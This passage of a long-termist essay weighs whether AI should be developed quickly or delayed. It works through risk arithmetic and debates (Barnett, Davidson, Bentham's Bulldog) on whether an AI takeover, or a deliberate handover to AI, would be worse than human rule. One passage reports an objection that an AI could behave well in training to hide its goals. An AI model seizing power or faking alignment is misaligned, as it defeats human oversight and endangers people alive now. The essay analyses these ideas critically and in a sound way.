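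Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%, and the EA Forum's entry *Time of perils* cites him for the view that the danger will last only a few centuries. He adds that Thorstad's conclusion requires more than 99% confidence that such a state won't be reached. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a risk of 20% per century lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If that scenario has only a 5% probability and the danger otherwise persists, the expected value is still about eight centuries, eighty times what it would be if the danger were certain to persist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% for lasting safety by some route, but when a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author could offer only a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the value would be about 0.9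 centuries. The result is also sensitive to the assumed drop to 0.01%, a two-thousandfold reduction in risk.

One commenter on Thorstad's work replied that engineers routinely achieve reductions of this size, for example in aircraft. But engineers learned to make aircraft safe by studying crashes, which wouldn't work for human extinction because no one would survive to study it.

Other critics object to assuming a constant risk, because long survival would be evidence of a low rate. This is a sound objection to using a single rate for the distant future, but it doesn't show that today's risk will fall. It can also lead to a mistake another commenter described, which is to combine the high risk from one possible world with the long future from another.

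Suppose the risk per century is either 20% forever or 0.01% forever, with equal odds. The average risk is about 10%, and the average future after surviving this century is about 5,000 centuries. Multiplying these averages would make cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth 50 centuries. But the cut is worth only a tenth of a century in either case, so its expected value is also a tenth of a century. Multiplying the averages overstates the benefit 500 times because it combines a high risk with a long future, which never occur together in this example.

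Another argument is historical. Existential risk was low for most of the past, and Ord's estimates suggest it is high now, so a return to low risk need not be more surprising than a permanent change to high risk. One commenter imagined waking from frozen sleep in the 41st century and asked whether anyone would expect that world to be as perilous as ours. The example is less persuasive than it sounds, because anyone who wakes up already knows that humanity survived.

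Launching superintelligence is a transition risk, so humanity may have to face it only once. But the risk would return if someone could later build a second, misaligned system and the first couldn't stop it. Preventing such rivals is one of five conditions Bernard lists for AI to end the time of perils. The AI must also be able to deal with the other existential risks and stay aligned indefinitely, bad actors must never control it, and no unknown danger must appear. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 33%. Bernard warns that such conditions are correlated, since an AI that can deal with other risks is also more likely to be able to stop a rival, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

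A time of perils helps the case for fast AI only if AI ends it. Shulman gives seven reasons to expect lasting safety and mentions AI in only two of them. The other five include cheap detection of pathogens, protection from nuclear winter and settlements in space. AI might bring these forward, but people might also achieve them without it. If that took 50 years, never launching AI would expose humanity to only 50 years of background risk, which is 3.4% at one in fifteen per century and 29% at Alexander's baseline. If the risk from AI were higher than this background risk, launching it would be worse than never building it, even if a successful launch immediately removed all other danger.

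## Would human rule be better than rule by AI?

Most of the models so far count a launch as a success if humanity survives and stays in charge, and as a total loss if AI takes over. Anyone who worries about misgovernance has reason to doubt that survival and human control are enough for success, because the people in charge might waste or ruin the future. Matthew Barnett doubts that an AI takeover would be a total loss, because the AI systems that replaced humanity might have good lives.

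### Why a small risk can outweigh a long delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the classic argument for putting survival first. He began by estimating how many possible lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

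Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, although these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If a civilization could use the stars for a billion years, one percentage point of existential risk would reduce expected value as much as a delay of ten million years, which is roughly Bostrom's own figure. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one in a hundred million.

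This argument concerns total risk, and delaying AI adds background risk, so the argument doesn't automatically favour delay. Wealth, cures and the lives lost during a delay hardly count, which is why Binder's formula can leave them out. The argument also requires the impersonal view, as Bostrom acknowledged in the same paper.

### Barnett's objection

Barnett accepts Bostrom's reasoning for a giant asteroid, which might destroy all complex life on Earth. He denies that it applies to an AI takeover, for the following reasons:

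1. Extinction matters so much in Bostrom's argument because it would leave the stars without anyone to use them.
2. AI systems capable of destroying humanity would probably survive, build a civilization and spread through space.
3. Utilitarians count wellbeing, or the satisfaction of preferences, equally whoever has it, so they have no basic reason to prefer humans.
4. An AI takeover would therefore destroy most of the future's value only if the AI civilization contained much less value than a human one.

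Barnett calls such a takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". He thinks it would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but he weighs their deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save, not against 10²³ future lives.

If Barnett is right, the standard case for delay needs another premise. Its supporters can offer evidence that AI successors would create less value, or they can hold that the human species matters for its own sake. Barnett calls the second view "human species preservationism" in his 2024 essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and rejects it as a prejudice. He points out that it could justify delaying a cure for aging by a century, letting billions of people die, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He thinks a long delay is clearly beneficial only if one accepts this view. He still supports alignment work, because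 aligned AI would be better for people alive today.

Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk is compatible with the objection. It covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential, and AI built on Earth might qualify as such life. A definition that mentions human extinction determines whether a takeover counts as an existential risk, but not how much value would be lost.

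The second step doesn't hold for every AI disaster. Toby Tremlett replied to Barnett that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can keep running without humans. If everyone died, the power stations would soon fail and the AI would stop too. That would be as final as the asteroid, so an analyst who accepts Barnett's argument still has to distinguish takeovers from extinction through misuse.

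### Would AI successors create as much value?

AI systems might have no experiences at all. Bostrom calls a technologically advanced world with nobody to enjoy it "a Disneyland without children". Such a world would have no value to anyone who values only conscious wellbeing. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because nobody has shown that living tissue has a special quality that computers must lack.

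*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives two reasons to think that AIs might be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, which a machine might imitate.

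The octopus is weaker evidence than it appears, because octopuses and humans both have nerve cells and a living body to protect. One reader of the essay added that the example won't persuade people who think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. They can accept that consciousness evolved several times and still doubt that it belongs to the part of the mind that achieves goals. Another reader, Dylan Richardson, told Barnett that AI experience might come in brief flashes or belong to one enormous mind. It's hard to say how much value either would have, or whether it would amount to a civilization.

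Conscious AI might still care about nothing worthwhile. Barnett quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks comparing AI to the companies people create is as reasonable as comparing it to the children they raise. An "automated PepsiCo" might spread through the universe maximizing something like profit. Barnett replies that AI systems learn from human writing, so their goals will probably involve human ideas of what matters. Even a civilization devoted to making paperclips might enjoy making them, the way a person enjoys owning an expensive watch.

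He also thinks humans set a low standard, which an AI civilization could exceed without much effort. Few people are utilitarians, birth rates are falling, and people seem to create other conscious beings mostly to use them, for example as meat.

These points weaken the case for human rule, but they are little help in estimating how much good either civilization would do on purpose. Suppose that deliberate effort to create good lives produces a thousand times as much value as the same resources produce by accident. A human civilization that spent 1% of its resources on this effort would create about ten times as much value from that 1% as from everything else. A small minority with this aim could therefore matter more than the habits of the majority, so we need to ask whether such a minority is more likely among humans or among AI systems. We at least know that some humans have this aim, whereas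 nobody knows what goals an AI that seized power would have.

Denkenberger, another commenter, argued that Barnett can reduce the stakes to eight billion lives only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. With 10²³ future lives at stake, an AI future that was worse by one part in ten trillion would lose the equivalent of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it, in which case the gain is some extra time under human control, which is tiny on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger replied that this argument requires near certainty that humans will eventually lose control. If there is even a 1% chance that they keep it permanently, and an AI future would be half as valuable, preventing the takeover is worth 5 × 10²⁰ lives.

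Denkenberger is right that the stakes are enormous if one counts future lives at all, but we can't infer from their size whether humans or AI would rule better. Someone who had no idea which would do better could not use the stakes as a reason for delay.

Some readers would delay to keep the choice open. If humans stay in control and later conclude that AI systems would make better use of the stars, they can hand the stars over, whereas AI that has taken over may never give anything back. Barnett objects that this counts as caution only for people who already trust human values, and that the present generation will die during the wait. The first objection is more serious here. An option is worth little if the people who hold it would never use it well, but it is hard to see how losing the option could help.

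People alive now also have claims that don't depend on the total amount of value in the universe. A flourishing AI civilization would not justify killing eight billion people to make room for it, just as a happier family's wish to move into a house would not justify killing the family that lives there. Many people also want their children, languages and traditions to survive. Barnett agrees that existing people have special claims, but he thinks their interest in longer lives favours developing AI quickly. His argument is much less persuasive to someone who thinks the right not to be killed is stronger than a claim to faster medical progress.

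Some people welcome the replacement of humans by AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such ideas have gained support, and describes both moderates who oppose any cruelty to humans and an attempt in 2015 to found a religion that would worship AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that these ideas may spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk. That is a reason to examine them carefully, but it can't show that they are false, and the belief that nothing could replace humanity is also comforting.

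### Takeover by people or by AI

Human control could also mean that one person or a small group uses obedient AI to seize power. Tom Davidson tentatively concluded in a January 2025 essay that this would be worse than a takeover by AI itself. Forethought republished the essay as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

Davidson's main reason is how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution favored selfishness and cruelty whenever they helped, and people still often benefit from behaving badly. Developers can reward AI for being kind and honest, and can watch it far more closely than a society watches its members. Davidson found the AI systems of the time nicer than most people. He also thought that a human dictator would be more likely to be vengeful or sadistic, and that an AI capable of seizing the world would be less likely to make stupid and disastrous mistakes.

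The relevant comparison is between the humans and AI systems that would actually seize power, and they may be unlike the average human or AI. Suppose, for illustration, that we score values out of 100, with higher scores being better, and that the scores follow bell curves. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, because we know less about what they will value. If only those with scores below 30 would seize power, the humans who did so would average 26 and the AI systems 14, even though AI systems score higher overall.

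Davidson accepts this kind of reasoning but thinks it exaggerates the danger from AI. Whether an AI seizes power depends largely on whether it respects rules and human control, which is partly separate from how good its goals are. A takeover would prove that developers had failed to teach it restraint, but they might still have taught it kindness. The same reasoning applies to humans, since people willing to seize the world are probably unusually ruthless. But a dictator might behave better after winning, because he would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

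Davidson also acknowledges a weakness in his own case. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as programming, that reward success rather than decency. Systems trained this way might use much of the future for things that have no value to people.

Readers raised further objections on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared under the title *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One objection was that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns the reward, so this behaviour may be little evidence of what it would do with absolute power. One commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it turns out to be hard. This seems correct, so the comparison can't be settled separately from the dispute over AI risk.

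Other readers thought human tyranny easier to survive, because few people want everyone dead and most want something from others, even if only obedience or admiration. Survivors may later recover their freedom. Some replied that a dictator with advanced AI might become immortal and prefer artificial companions. Readers also disagreed about whether a tyrant would claim distant galaxies. One who cared only about Earth might leave them to others, but one who wanted to live as long as possible might take every star for its energy.

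The worst outcomes may be less bad under AI rule than under human rule. An indifferent AI would not want to make people suffer, whereas humans have tortured one another out of revenge, faith and pleasure. Someone who fears extreme suffering more than extinction could therefore prefer an AI takeover, even if they expected a human takeover to go better on average.

None of this shows that AI rule would be better than ordinary human government, because Davidson compares two kinds of takeover.

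### Handing over on purpose

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually choose to let AI make most important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, guesses that a future run by humans in the usual unplanned way would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise between moral theories, which would itself have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. On these guesses, ordinary human rule would achieve less than 1% of the best possible future's value.

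The low figure comes partly from disagreements about ethics. Some philosophers want the greatest total wellbeing, even if it consists of vast numbers of barely happy lives. Others think an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some minimum. A universe ideal by the first standard might be worse than an empty one by the second. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans would find the right answer or act on it, and fears that they would ignore the suffering of digital minds.

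Bentham's Bulldog says it would be "extremely bad" to give a misaligned AI control of the world. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a handover only after strong evidence of alignment, trials on less important decisions, and proof that the AI can reason well about ethics and will keep revising its views. To limit the loss of human control, people could keep the solar system while AI decided how to use more distant resources.

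Philosophers would find it hard to certify that an AI had found the right moral theory, since they disagree about what that theory is. Even if the plan is sound, it gives little support to a hurried launch. Bentham's Bulldog mainly addresses whether to hand power to AI, not when, and waiting for proof of alignment could mean a long delay. The argument counts much more strongly against a permanent ban on advanced AI than against a delay, because a ban would rule out the handover.

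### How much a takeover would destroy

Suppose that humans stay in charge but govern badly, and their future keeps only 40% of the possible value, while a future run by AI keeps 0%, 20% or 40%. These figures are assumptions that no available evidence can confirm. The loss from an AI takeover is then 40, 20 or 0 percentage points, respectively. If humans governed perfectly and kept 100%, the loss would be 100, 80 or 60 points.

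To put this into Binder's model, let s be the share of the human future's value that a takeover destroys. With human rule worth 40%, s is 1, ½ or 0. An AI risk of r now reduces the expected value of a launch by the fraction sr instead of r, so the acceptable AI risk becomes

r* = λ/[s(λ + γ)].

The table uses safety progress of 10% a year and assumes that a background catastrophe leaves neither humans nor AI.

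| Value of AI-run future | Loss from takeover | Acceptable AI risk at 50% per century | At one in fifteen per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 points | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 20 points | 13% | 1.4% |
| 40% | None | Any | Any |

Halving the loss from an AI takeover doubles the acceptable AI risk. If AI risk is 20% today, halving the loss also shortens the best wait by about seven years, from 11 years to 4 at the higher baseline and from 34 to 27 at the lower one. In the middle row, a plague that killed everyone would destroy 40 points of value and a takeover would destroy 20, so each percentage point of plague risk matters as much as two percentage points of takeover risk.

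In the last row, waiting only adds background risk, so under the model it is best to launch at once even if a takeover is certain. Few people would accept that, because the calculation gives no separate weight to the eight billion people who might die. The AI-run future could also be worse than nothing, for example if it contained enormous suffering. If its value were −20%, the loss would be 60 points and the acceptable AI risk at the higher baseline would fall to 4.3%.

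A low opinion of human government makes an AI takeover look less bad, but only if the AI's values don't depend on the people who build it. Institutions bad enough to waste 60% of the future might build AI with the same vices.
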